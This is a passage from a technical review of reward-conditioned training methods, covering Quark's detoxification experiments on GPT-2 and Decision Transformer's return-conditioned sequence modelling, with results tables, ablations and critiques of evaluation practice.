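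The model has still learned from other prompts what replies after r₅ are like, and it may be able to continue the hostile prompt in the same way. Quark depends on this kind of generalisation because the initial pool has only one reply per prompt. Each prompt therefore appears with just one token, and only 17,000 of the 85,000 prompts appear with r₅. The risk is greatest when replies to a whole class of prompts, such as those that already contain an insult, rarely receive r₅.

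Exploration tests these guesses. In each round, the model answers the hostile prompt with r₅ in front of it, and the reward function scores the reply. If the score is high enough, the reply enters the pool as the missing r₅ example; otherwise, it enters with a lower token. However, replies to easier prompts keep raising the score needed for r₅. In the second round of the example, a reply to the hostile prompt that scored 0.80 would greatly improve on the previous best of 0.55 but would not earn r₅ or even r₄. If no reply to the prompt can score above 0.6, the model never gets an r₅ example for it.

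The published experiments provide little evidence on how much this matters. Lu and colleagues measured toxicity on non-toxic test prompts, where good replies should be common. They also tried to get positive text from negative prompts, and succeeded about half as often as with neutral ones. But PPO showed a similar gap, so negative prompts may simply be harder, regardless of how training ranks the replies.

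Several other methods compare replies only with others to the same prompt. Dong and colleagues do so partly because developers commonly train reward models on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so there is little reason to trust the models' comparisons across prompts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each reward with the share of the original model's replies to that prompt that score no higher. On this scale every prompt has a top fifth, and the standard stays fixed during training because replies are always compared with the original model's.

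Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, use both kinds of ranking in experiments on protein design. When the reward depends only on the protein, they rank each new protein's reward against the last 4,000, because a mediocre sample can rank highly in a small batch of poor ones. When the reward also depends on the input, they rank 25 outputs for the same input. A reward of 5 might be high for a hard input and low for an easy one, and they call a rank across inputs a "mathematically invalid quantile". Their formula needs the probability that an output beats another for the same input, which a pooled rank does not measure. Quark's pooled label is still a valid condition to train on, but it partly reflects how easy the prompt was.

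Ranking replies within each prompt would have its own drawbacks for Quark. The model would have to write at least 425,000 replies per round instead of 85,000 to fill five quantiles for every prompt. The best token, r₅, would also no longer reflect the same standard across prompts. The hostile prompt's reply that scored 0.55 would get r₅, and if a prompt had only toxic replies, the least toxic would get it.

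## What Quark's experiments found

In 2022 Lu and colleagues tested whether Quark could reduce toxic text, unwanted sentiment and repetition in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They used a model with 124 million parameters for the repetition test and one with 774 million for the other two. Both models are tiny by later standards, and they only continue text rather than follow instructions. The results matter today mainly as history, because they showed that reward tokens could compete with PPO on language tasks.

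### Toxicity

The toxicity test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. After training on 85,000 of them, the model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. Perspective API scored each continuation for toxicity. A higher score means more toxic text, the reverse of the reward scale. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

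Lu and colleagues took the highest toxicity score among the 25 samples for each prompt and averaged these scores over the prompts. They also counted the prompts with at least one toxic sample. To check whether the writing was still fluent, they measured the samples' perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model. A perplexity of 12 means that each token was about as hard for the larger model to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely ones. Fluent text usually has low perplexity. They measured variety by dividing the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words by the length of the text.

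| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic sample | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

DExperts steers GPT-2 while it writes, using two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text. It removed much of the toxicity but nearly tripled the perplexity. Quark and PPO removed more toxicity and reduced fluency far less. Quark's advantage over PPO in toxicity was small, about 90 prompts in 10,000, but it also had lower perplexity.

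The reduction in toxicity carried over from web text to fiction when Lu and colleagues repeated the test on WritingPrompts, a set of story ideas not used in training. GPT-2 produced a toxic sample for 61.0% of these prompts, PPO for 4.8% and Quark for 1.8%. Perplexity was 12.99 for GPT-2, 15.49 for PPO and 14.49 for Quark.

### Sentiment and repetition

For the sentiment test, the reward came from a small classifier trained on film reviews. The hard part was continuing a negative opening positively. GPT-2 produced no positive continuations for the 2,500 negative test prompts. Quark's continuations were positive 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for PPO and 36.4% for DExperts. From neutral prompts, Quark reached 95.0% and PPO 94.1%. When the goal was negative text, 27.5% of Quark's continuations of positive openings stayed positive, compared with 32.2% for PPO.

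Another task was to reduce repetition, since GPT-2 tends to loop when it always picks the most likely next token. In one example from Lu and colleagues, an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 continued an article about a military officer with a promotion to lieutenant colonel in every year from 1951 to 1963. The reward was a diversity score, the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. If 60% of the two-word sequences, 70% of the three-word sequences and 80% of the four-word sequences are distinct, the score is 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.8, or about 0.34.

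Here Quark did worse than unlikelihood training, an older method that adds a term to the training objective to lower the probability of tokens the model should avoid, in this case repeated ones. In the table, MAUVE automatically measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 the best score. Human raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5.

| Training | Repeated word pairs | Diversity | MAUVE | Human rating |
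|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.2% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 39.9% | 0.35 | 0.74 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 24.1% | 0.61 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Quark with unlikelihood | 18.8% | 0.67 | 0.82 | 3.87 |

Lu and colleagues were not surprised that unlikelihood training did better, because it penalises repetition directly at each token, while Quark has only one score for the whole passage. They were more surprised by how well the two methods worked together. The combination came close to the 4.07 that raters gave the original Wikipedia text. However, the reward counts repeated phrases, not factual errors. In the officer example, the combined model wrote varied prose in which he founded the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1951, although it dates from 1885.

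Zheng, Ke and colleagues (*Click*, 2023) did better on the same test with a method that makes a bad sample less likely relative to a good one for the same prompt. Only 20.2% of word pairs in its samples were repeats, diversity was 0.72 and MAUVE was 0.93. They calculated that about 95% of the human-written passages in the training set have a diversity above 0.75, so even the best of these models produced more repetitive text than people usually write. They could not ask raters to compare their samples with Quark's because Quark's were not public.

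### What each part of the method contributes

Lu and colleagues varied the parts of Quark one at a time on the toxicity task, using a separate set of validation prompts. More quantiles led to lower toxicity and slightly worse fluency. This is expected because more quantiles make each label narrower. The best token marks the top 11% of the pool with nine quantiles, compared with the top 20% with five.

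Removing the KL penalty changed Quark's results only slightly. The share of prompts for which the model produced a toxic sample fell from 3.5% to 3.1%, and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. One likely reason is that Quark trains on the model's own samples, good and bad, which already keeps it near its starting point. The penalty mattered more in a later variant by Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024). *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* replaced the tokens with worded labels and added a term that encourages varied output. This variant needed the KL penalty to keep the model from scoring low on toxicity by writing gibberish.

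Exploration had a much larger effect. With the number of parameter updates fixed, more frequent rounds of sampling reduced toxicity and increased variety, while perplexity first fell and then rose. Lu and colleagues suggest that a larger pool at first reduces overfitting, but that continuing to push toxicity down later starts to reduce fluency.

The choice of token for exploration was just as important:

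| Source of new samples | Quantiles used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 |
| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 |
| Current model, no token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 |

Sampling new replies under random tokens worked hardly better than sampling them from the original model. Both runs still had labelled data and could be conditioned on the best token at the end, but few of the replies added to the pool were better than those already in it. Much of Quark's improvement therefore comes from repeated sampling under the best token, which is expected because a single round of conditioning can change a model only to a limited extent.

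### Training on the best quantile alone

An ablation removed the four lower quantiles from Quark's training, since an operator who only ever requests the best token may not need them. This turns Quark into filtered imitation, which trains only on the high-reward data. The average maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.115, and the share of prompts with a toxic sample fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the measure of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43.

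Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the replies in the best quantile. Each round of exploration then sampled from the narrowed model, and the best samples became the next training set. Ferbach and colleagues describe the same tendency in their analysis of self-selected training data, where lower-scoring outputs disappear and the rest become more alike. The other quantiles give the model more varied text, and their tokens mark that text as lower-scoring.

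The loss of variety also makes the toxicity figures look better. The highest score among 25 varied samples will usually exceed the highest among 25 near-copies, even if the average toxicity is the same. Part of the fall from 0.194 to 0.115 may therefore reflect narrower output rather than less toxic language.

The ablation only partly shows how much the labels help. Filtering reduced toxicity more than Quark did, but it also reduced fluency more, so a filtered run with fewer updates or a stronger KL penalty might have matched Quark on both. The run without tokens also trained only on the best quantile, yet its average maximum toxicity was 0.263, more than twice that of the filtered run with a token. Conditioning on reward cannot explain this gap, because a token that is the same in every training example carries no information about reward. The same comparison with filtering applies to Decision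 Transformer in control tasks.

### When the scorer is also the judge

Perspective API supplied both the reward and the final toxicity scores. Deng and Raffel (2023) pointed out in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that the film-review classifier was also used for both purposes in the sentiment test. A model trained against a scorer can learn to avoid anything the scorer penalizes, including harmless words that it wrongly associates with toxicity. The model's score then improves more than its text does. PPO had the same advantage as Quark, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect, but the comparison with DExperts is not.

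*Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* later compared new runs of Quark with TOLE, a method that scores individual tokens. TOLE's toxicity reward came from a classifier trained on public comments, and Quark appears to have used the same classifier. Perspective was used only for evaluation. Quark produced a toxic sample for 11.8% of the prompts, more than three times the share that Lu and colleagues reported, and TOLE did so for 10.5%. Differences in implementation and in the version of Perspective may account for some of the increase, but the result suggests that Quark's original score was partly due to training on Perspective scores, which were also used to evaluate it.

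In the sentiment test, changing the reward classifier made almost no difference. Quark turned 47.3% of negative openings positive in the new runs, compared with 46.6% in the original, while TOLE reached 69.4%. The two classifiers were trained on versions of the same collection of film reviews, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

Perspective also changed, because Google updated it, often without notice. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This affects Quark's results because Lu and colleagues scored their own samples in early 2022 but took the figures for GPT-2, DExperts and further training from an earlier paper.

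Later scores allow a rough correction. Deng and Raffel rescored the older models' samples in mid-2023, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored Quark a few months later. The share of prompts with a toxic sample became 25.7% for GPT-2, 2.1% for DExperts and 1.8% for Quark. Quark's share is still about a fourteenth of GPT-2's. Its large lead over DExperts nearly disappears on this measure, though it keeps its advantage in fluency.

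### What the human raters found

Lu and colleagues also had people rate toxicity, as a check on the automatic scorer. For each of the two toxicity datasets, they drew 100 prompts and two samples per prompt from each model. Three raters judged each pair of samples and could call a tie. On RealToxicityPrompts, raters found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, they found Quark less toxic in 12% of cases and more toxic in 12%, and the figures were the same against further training on non-toxic text. Lu and colleagues nevertheless write that raters found Quark less toxic than every alternative. On the story prompts, raters did find Quark less toxic than PPO more often (15% of cases) than they found it more toxic (8%).

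These ratings support the claim that Quark improved on GPT-2, but they are too few to confirm its small lead over PPO. If toxic samples were spread evenly across the prompts, 200 samples would include about six toxic ones if they came from GPT-2 and fewer than one if they came from either PPO or Quark. The raters also judged only which of two texts was less rude or disrespectful, so they could agree that one was milder even when neither was toxic.

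The other rating studies were similar in size. The sentiment study used 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. When the aim was positive text, raters found Quark more positive than PPO in 16% of cases and less positive in 6%. When the aim was negative text, they found Quark more negative in 37% of cases and less negative in 21%. The repetition study used 100 prompts, and its raters agreed moderately on overall quality, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

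Such ratings can also fail to show what a model no longer writes about. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that reducing automatic toxicity scores made language models worse at modelling texts about marginalised groups and texts in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the scorer's remaining high toxicity scores. Some of the samples still scored as toxic after Quark's training may therefore be false alarms, and the training may also have removed some harmless mentions of minorities.

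Lu and colleagues warn that their models inherit the biases and limits of Perspective. Perplexity and counts of distinct word pairs would not reveal such a bias, because a model can avoid a subject altogether and still write fluent, varied text.

### Deleting the low-reward tokens

A model trained with Quark needs bad replies and their tokens to learn how they differ from good ones, so it also learns to write toxic text on request. To address this risk, Lu and colleagues propose erasing the worst quantiles' embeddings before a public release.

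Deleting the embedding removes a convenient way to request toxic text, but the patterns of toxic writing are spread across the network's other parameters, which deletion leaves unchanged. Someone with the model's weights could train a new embedding on a small set of toxic examples and might recover much of what the old one did. Toxic prompts would also still produce toxic text, as would leaving out the reward token, a case that Quark's training does not cover. The proposal is therefore better suited to a service that controls the model's inputs than to a release of the weights.

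Lu and colleagues consider the added risk small, because anyone who wants a toxic model can already fine-tune one without Quark. Quark's training loop would also produce one directly if someone reversed the reward.

### Later methods and larger models

Other methods soon improved on Quark's toxicity results. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022), which trains a model to revise drafts, reported a toxic sample for 2.6% of the prompts at a perplexity of 11.81, both better than Quark's figures. Deng and Raffel left GPT-2 unchanged and used a small reward model during generation to raise the probability of tokens with high predicted reward. One setting matched the rescored Quark's average maximum toxicity of 0.148 and produced a toxic sample for 0.5% of the prompts, at a slightly higher perplexity of 13.70. Running GPT-2 this way took 3.4 times as much computation, but the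 method added only about 3% for a model with 65 billion parameters.

The benchmark is still used to test models much newer than those it was built for. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on 1,199 of the benchmark's harder prompts and measured a toxic rate of 29.5% before any intervention.

*Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (Lu, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) also used Quark's training loop to steer a larger model, GPT-3, without changing its parameters. The loop trained only a small adapter, a second language model whose next-token probabilities are multiplied by GPT-3's. With the adapter, the share of prompts with a toxic sample fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. In another task, GPT-3 had to write a sentence containing given words in a given order. It succeeded 37% of the time alone and 89% with an adapter, compared with 85% for GPT-4. The reward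 for this task combined a simple check of the words with a fluency score, which shows that Quark was also useful with rewards other than toxicity and sentiment classifiers.

The same work weakens the claim that Quark is better than PPO. Lu, Brahman and colleagues trained the adapter for GPT-2 with each algorithm. With PPO, the model produced a toxic sample for 2.9% of the prompts, compared with 3.1% for Quark. Quark had a slightly lower perplexity, 11.94 against 12.47. The two methods were also close in 2022, and which one does better seems to depend on the set-up.

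Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a six-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. They changed Quark to rank several summaries of the same post against each other instead of ranking the whole pool, and found this change crucial for training. This is direct evidence that pooled ranking can fail when some prompts earn higher rewards than others.

With that change, Quark scored higher than PPO on the reward model (3.52 against 3.38) and used about a sixth as many training prompts. But GPT-4 preferred Quark's summaries to PPO's only 36% of the time. Quark's summaries were about a quarter shorter than PPO's, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the variant with worded labels wrote even shorter summaries and won half of its comparisons with PPO.

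## How Decision Transformer turns control into sequence prediction

Quark gives each reply a single label. In a control task the return-to-go changes from step to step, so Decision Transformer treats an episode as a sequence with a new label before each action. Chen and colleagues train a small GPT-style network to predict the actions in that sequence.

### The sequence and the network

An episode of T steps becomes

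R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

where R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ the state and aₜ the action. If a recorded episode earned rewards of 1, 4 and 2, its returns-to-go are 7, 6 and 2, and the sequence is 7, s₁, a₁, 6, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃, a₃.

Decision Transformer takes numbers as input, whereas a language model looks up each token in a fixed vocabulary. The return-to-go is a single number, the state of a simulated robot is a list of positions and speeds, and the action is a list of motor forces. A separate linear layer turns each of these three kinds of input into an embedding of 128 numbers, except that images from video games go through a convolutional network. Because the return is a number, returns of 7.0 and 7.1 get similar embeddings and the operator can request a value that never occurs in the data, neither of which is true of Quark's reward tokens.

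The input must also encode when each entry occurred. Decision Transformer adds a learned vector for the step in the episode, rather than for each token's position in the sequence as GPT does, so the return, state and action of step 12 all receive the same vector.

The transformer combines these embeddings through self-attention. It computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The output at a position is a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on tokens whose keys best match that position's query. A causal mask restricts the average to the current and earlier positions, so the prediction of a₂ can use only 7, s₁, a₁, 6 and s₂.

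The input covers only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for walking and running robots, 30 for three Atari games and 50 for Pong. The robot version's three layers have roughly 600,000 parameters in total, less than a thousandth as many as the GPT-2 model in Quark's toxicity experiment.

The network trains on stretches of K steps from the dataset. At each state's position it predicts the next action, and the loss compares the prediction with the recorded action. For a choice among a few buttons, the loss is cross-entropy, as in a language model. For motor forces, it is the squared distance. This brings back the problem Schmidhuber described, where the network averages two good but opposite actions. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also predicting states and returns, so the loss covers only actions.

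The pseudocode in the Decision Transformer paper appears to read the predicted action from the action token's position, not from the state token's position as the text describes. A reimplementation should follow the text, because that action token is the recorded action itself, and the network could copy it.

### A three-step episode

At the start of a new episode nobody knows the return-to-go, so the operator supplies the desired one. As in upside-down reinforcement learning, the algorithm then subtracts each reward from the request. It adds the result to the sequence as the next label. A request for a return of 10 might go as follows:

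| Step | Input | Output | Reward received | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, s₁ | a₁ | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 10, s₁, a₁, 7, s₂ | a₂ | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 10, s₁, a₁, 7, s₂, a₂, 2, s₃ | a₃ | 2 | 0 |

Here the episode earns exactly 10. If the second reward had been 1 instead of 5, the third request would have been 6. The data might contain no final step that earned that much, so the network would have to extrapolate. If the first reward had been 9, the next request would have been only 1. An ideal model would then act like past episodes that earned 1 from that point, even if much more was available, because it selects actions to match the requested return rather than to maximize it.

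Chen and colleagues use the future return, or return-to-go, as the label because they want to choose actions based on what should happen next. If the sequence contained only states, actions and past rewards, the operator could not request a return, and the model would imitate the data's usual behaviour. Past rewards can still be recovered by subtracting each return-to-go from the one before it. If the return-to-go falls from 10 to 7, the reward was 3.

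### Shortest paths from random walks

To illustrate the method, Chen and colleagues trained a model to find the shortest path through a graph of 20 nodes joined by one-way links. The state is the current node and the action is the next one. Each step from a node other than the goal earns −1, so the return is minus the number of steps to the goal. The training data were 1,000 random walks of ten steps each, with no expert demonstrations.

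A smaller graph shows how good paths can come from such data. Suppose the goal is G and the data contain two walks:

| Walk | Nodes visited | Returns-to-go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C, G | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0 |
| 2 | D, B, G | −2, −1, 0 |

The shortest path from A to G goes through B. Neither walk follows it, but walk 1 contains the step from A to B and walk 2 contains the step from B to G.

The usual procedure would not find this path if the operator requested −4 at A, the only return recorded there. After one step the request would be −3, and the model would repeat walk 1. But in the shortest-path experiment, the model also predicts returns and generates a new one at every node. The data for B contain both −3 and −1. If the model generates −1, it goes straight to G.

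Without adjustment, the model would generate returns about as often as they occur in random walks, many of which are slow. Chen and colleagues therefore add a preference for high returns by multiplying the model's probability for a path of k steps by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the maximum length, here 10. This factor is about 110 times as large for three steps as for six. If the model gives three steps a probability of 5% and six steps 50%, three steps become 11 times as likely as six. A length with zero probability stays at zero, so the preference can only favour returns to which the model already gives some probability. Like Kumar and colleagues' randomised request, it shifts the distribution of returns, and the model still predicts the actions.

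The generated paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. Chen and colleagues report that 15.8% of the generated paths joined pieces of different walks, which is known as stitching. The rest followed a segment of a recorded walk. The experiment shows that a model can learn near-optimal behaviour from random data without demonstrations or dynamic programming.

The conditions were favourable, though. The graph is deterministic, and 10,000 recorded steps give an average of 500 for each node, so the data probably already contained many of the shortest paths. Chen and colleagues used the preference for high returns in this experiment only. In their other tests, the operator chose one number and the algorithm subtracted rewards from it.

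The method also does not guarantee stitching. In the data, the return-to-go rises by exactly 1 with each step towards the goal. A network that had learned this rule perfectly would give a return-to-go of −1 no probability at B if it had been −4 at A. It could find the short path only if it gave −2 some probability at A from the start, although no walk had shown that −2 was possible from there. Dynamic programming can work out the −2 from the recorded steps. It would value B at −1 because G is one step away, and then value A at −2 because B is one step from A.

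### The case for the sequence view

Chen and colleagues argue that sequence prediction avoids several difficulties of value learning. Q-learning computes its training targets partly from its own value estimates. This is called bootstrapping, and it can make training unstable when combined with neural networks and data from other policies. Decision Transformer instead learns to predict recorded actions, so its targets stay the same throughout training.

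A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Offline methods therefore lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions or keep the policy close to the data. Chen and colleagues conjecture that Decision Transformer does not need these measures because it never maximises a learned function.

Adding up rewards without a discount also avoids making the policy short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away would count for less than 1% of its value.

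Treating control as sequence prediction also has a practical argument in its favor, which is that any progress in training large transformers could carry over to control. Chen and colleagues built their models on two public implementations of GPT.

Chen and colleagues also argue that attention helps with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. Q-learning passes information about a reward back one step at a time, whereas attention can link two distant steps directly. They tested this with a task in which an agent starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room and reaches a door, where it earns a reward only if it has picked up the key. They trained a version of the model that also predicted the return. Its predicted chance of success changed as the agent moved through the task, and its attention concentrated on moments such as picking up the key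 and reaching the door.

This shows that attention can find the important events, but not that the policy needs attention to learn from them. The return-to-go at the first step already indicates whether the agent reached the door with the key, so each episode is labelled with its outcome from the start. A network without attention would receive the same label. Imitating only the successful episodes also worked about as well on this task.

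*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates credit assignment from memory, the ability to recall a distant observation. Transformers helped reinforcement learning algorithms remember observations from 1,500 steps earlier, but did not improve long-term credit assignment. These algorithms did not condition on returns, so the result applies only indirectly to Decision Transformer. The paper also points out that Atari games and simulated robots, the main tests of Decision Transformer, need little memory and mostly give rewards soon after the actions that earn them.

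### Trajectory Transformer predicts the world and searches

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) proposed the Trajectory Transformer in the same month that Chen and colleagues proposed Decision Transformer. The Trajectory Transformer predicts states and rewards as well as actions, so it can simulate what would happen next, which Decision Transformer cannot do.

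Trajectory Transformer turns every number in a state or action into its own token by rounding it to one of a fixed set of values. A robot with 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action needs 15 tokens per step, including one for the reward, or 16 with a predicted return-to-go, while Decision Transformer needs three. The rounding can use intervals of equal width or, as in Quark, intervals that each hold an equal share of the data. On one running task, equal-width intervals were too coarse for precise control, and using equal shares instead more than doubled the score.

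To choose an action, Trajectory Transformer uses beam search, a method from language generation that extends several candidate sequences at once and keeps only the best ones. It samples likely continuations and ranks them by the rewards collected so far plus the predicted return-to-go. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, and the search starts again from the new state. The operator doesn't specify a target return, because the search looks for the highest one it can find. Sampling from the model keeps the plans close to behaviour in the data, where the model's predictions are more reliable.

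In one test, the model's predictions of a humanoid robot's movements still looked realistic after 100 steps. But choosing a single action could take several seconds with a long input, which is too slow for most robots.

The predicted return-to-go also reflects how the behaviour policy acted rather than how well the search could do. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, Janner and colleagues replaced this prediction with a value function trained by dynamic programming. Together, the sequence model and the value function solved most of the mazes, including larger ones where Decision Transformer scored zero. Janner and colleagues suggest that sequence models may be most useful when combined with dynamic programming, which Chen and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

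### What the history adds to the label

A policy could also use just the current state and return-to-go, as the methods of 2019 did. Chen and colleagues tested this by cutting the history to a single step, K = 1, in four Atari games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player, the scores were:

| Game | Full history | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
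| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Each state already contained several recent frames, so the network still had information about how objects were moving when the history was shortened. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier steps help the network identify which policy produced the actions. The data came from a program that improved as it learned, so skilful play in recent steps makes another skilful action more likely. If so, the history would act as a second label alongside the return.

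The benefit is much smaller for simulated walking and running, where the current state contains nearly everything the policy needs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a small network given only the current state and desired return matches Decision Transformer on most of these datasets. It attributes this to the return label mattering more than the transformer.

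A model can also benefit from a history without using attention. In *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (2022), Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one entry at a time and keeps a running summary. When trained on expert data to balance a simulated pendulum, the LSTM scored 985 out of 1,000 and Decision Transformer scored 455. A network that imitated the expert from the current state alone scored 62.

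Changing the requested return had no visible effect on either sequence model in these pendulum tasks. In the balancing task, this is probably because nearly all the expert episodes earned the same return, so the return label carried almost no information. That cannot explain the same result in the swing-up task, where returns varied.

### Moving the return out of the sequence

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the return-to-go should be a token. Successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so the sequence 10, 7, 2 contains the same information as the latest return-to-go, 2, and the past rewards, 3 and 5. If the states and actions already show everything relevant about the past, those rewards add nothing, and the policy needs only the latest return-to-go.

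Their model feeds only states and actions through the transformer. It adds the latest return just before predicting the action, using adaptive layer normalisation, which scales and shifts the network's internal values by amounts that depend on the return. The change raised the score by an average of 7.7 points across nine datasets of robot movement, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

Removing the redundant labels accounts for little of this gain. When Wang and colleagues kept the original design but hid the older returns from the network, the average rose by only 0.4 points. How the return enters the network therefore seems to matter more, which fits Kumar and colleagues' 2019 finding that multiplying the label into the layers worked better than appending it to the state. In the number puzzle 2048, neither change made any difference.

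The same group generalised the design a few months later in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They argue that a return is a single number and should not take as much computation as a detailed state. Removing returns from the input sequence shortens it from 3K to 2K tokens. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so its computation falls to about four ninths, or from 3,600 pairs to 1,600 when K is 20. Their model, SlimDT, can instead add the return to the states before the transformer or to the transformer's output.

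SlimDT averaged 82.6 on robot movement tasks, compared with 76.2 for Decision Transformer. More than half of the difference came from one hopping-robot dataset. The scores are identical to those of the group's January model, so they are not independent confirmation.

The new evidence comes from tasks in which a robot hand uses a pen, a hammer or a door. SlimDT averaged 53.1 and Decision Transformer 32.2. SlimDT's average uses the best of eight variants for each dataset, but even the best single variant averaged 48.3. Adaptive layer normalisation failed on these tasks, and a form of attention between the states and the whole series of returns worked best. Wang and colleagues suspect that sudden changes in reward reveal events that are hard to see in the states. If so, past rewards are useful after all, although they don't need separate tokens.

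In *DT-JEPA*, Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from adaptive layer normalisation. They tested four simulated robots on reward functions absent from the first stage of training. Decision Transformer averaged 66.6 with the return as a token and 68.8 with adaptive layer normalisation. Replacing the return with a learned prediction of the future raised the average to 87.3 with a value network and 80.4 without one. Their explanation is that very different futures can have the same return, so a single number gives the policy little information about which future to aim for.

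## Decision Transformer's results and the comparison with filtered imitation

In 2021 Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on video games, simulated robots and the key-and-door task. They compared it with a model trained to imitate all the recorded actions and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading value-based method, which keeps its value estimates low for actions rarely seen in the data. Decision Transformer matched or beat CQL on most tests, though newer value-based methods have since overtaken both. The comparison with imitation matters more today because it bears on whether a model learns anything from labelled bad data that it would miss if that data were deleted.

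### The 2021 benchmarks

The Atari data came from a Q-learning program that had played each game for 50 million steps as it learned. Chen and colleagues used 1% of those steps, or 500,000 per game, and trained each model three times from different random starting points. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional player.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation of all data | Imitation of best 10% |
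|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer scored higher than CQL in Breakout, slightly lower in Pong and far lower in Qbert. Its lead in Breakout is uncertain because its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 97.5. In Seaquest, every method scored only slightly better than random play.

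Chen and colleagues ran the robot tests on D4RL, a public collection of fixed datasets, using three datasets for each of three simulated robots that run, hop or walk. The "medium" data are a million steps from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" data are everything a learning program recorded on its way to that level. The "medium-expert" data add a million expert steps to the medium ones. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 across the nine datasets, CQL averaged 63.9, and imitation of all the data averaged 46.4.

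In the key-and-door task, the training episodes consisted of random actions. With 10,000 episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, CQL 13.3% and imitation of all the data 1.6%. With 1,000 episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time. Random play succeeds about 3% of the time, so the smaller dataset probably held about 30 successes. Imitating only the successful episodes worked about as well as Decision Transformer, reaching 69.9% with the smaller dataset and 95.1% with the larger one.

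Chen and colleagues also tested delayed rewards by moving all of the hopping robot's reward to the last step of each episode, leaving the states and actions unchanged. Decision Transformer's return-to-go then stayed constant until the end instead of counting down.

| Hopper dataset | Decision Transformer, normal | Delayed | CQL, normal | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 107.3 | 111.0 | 9.0 |
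| Medium | 67.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 5.2 |
| Medium-replay | 82.7 | 78.5 | 48.6 | 2.0 |

When rewards are delayed until the end of an episode, CQL has to pass the final reward back through hundreds of steps, whereas Decision Transformer's return label already includes it at every step. Filtered imitation is also unaffected, because moving rewards within an episode does not change the total return it filters by.

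### Discarding the bad data instead

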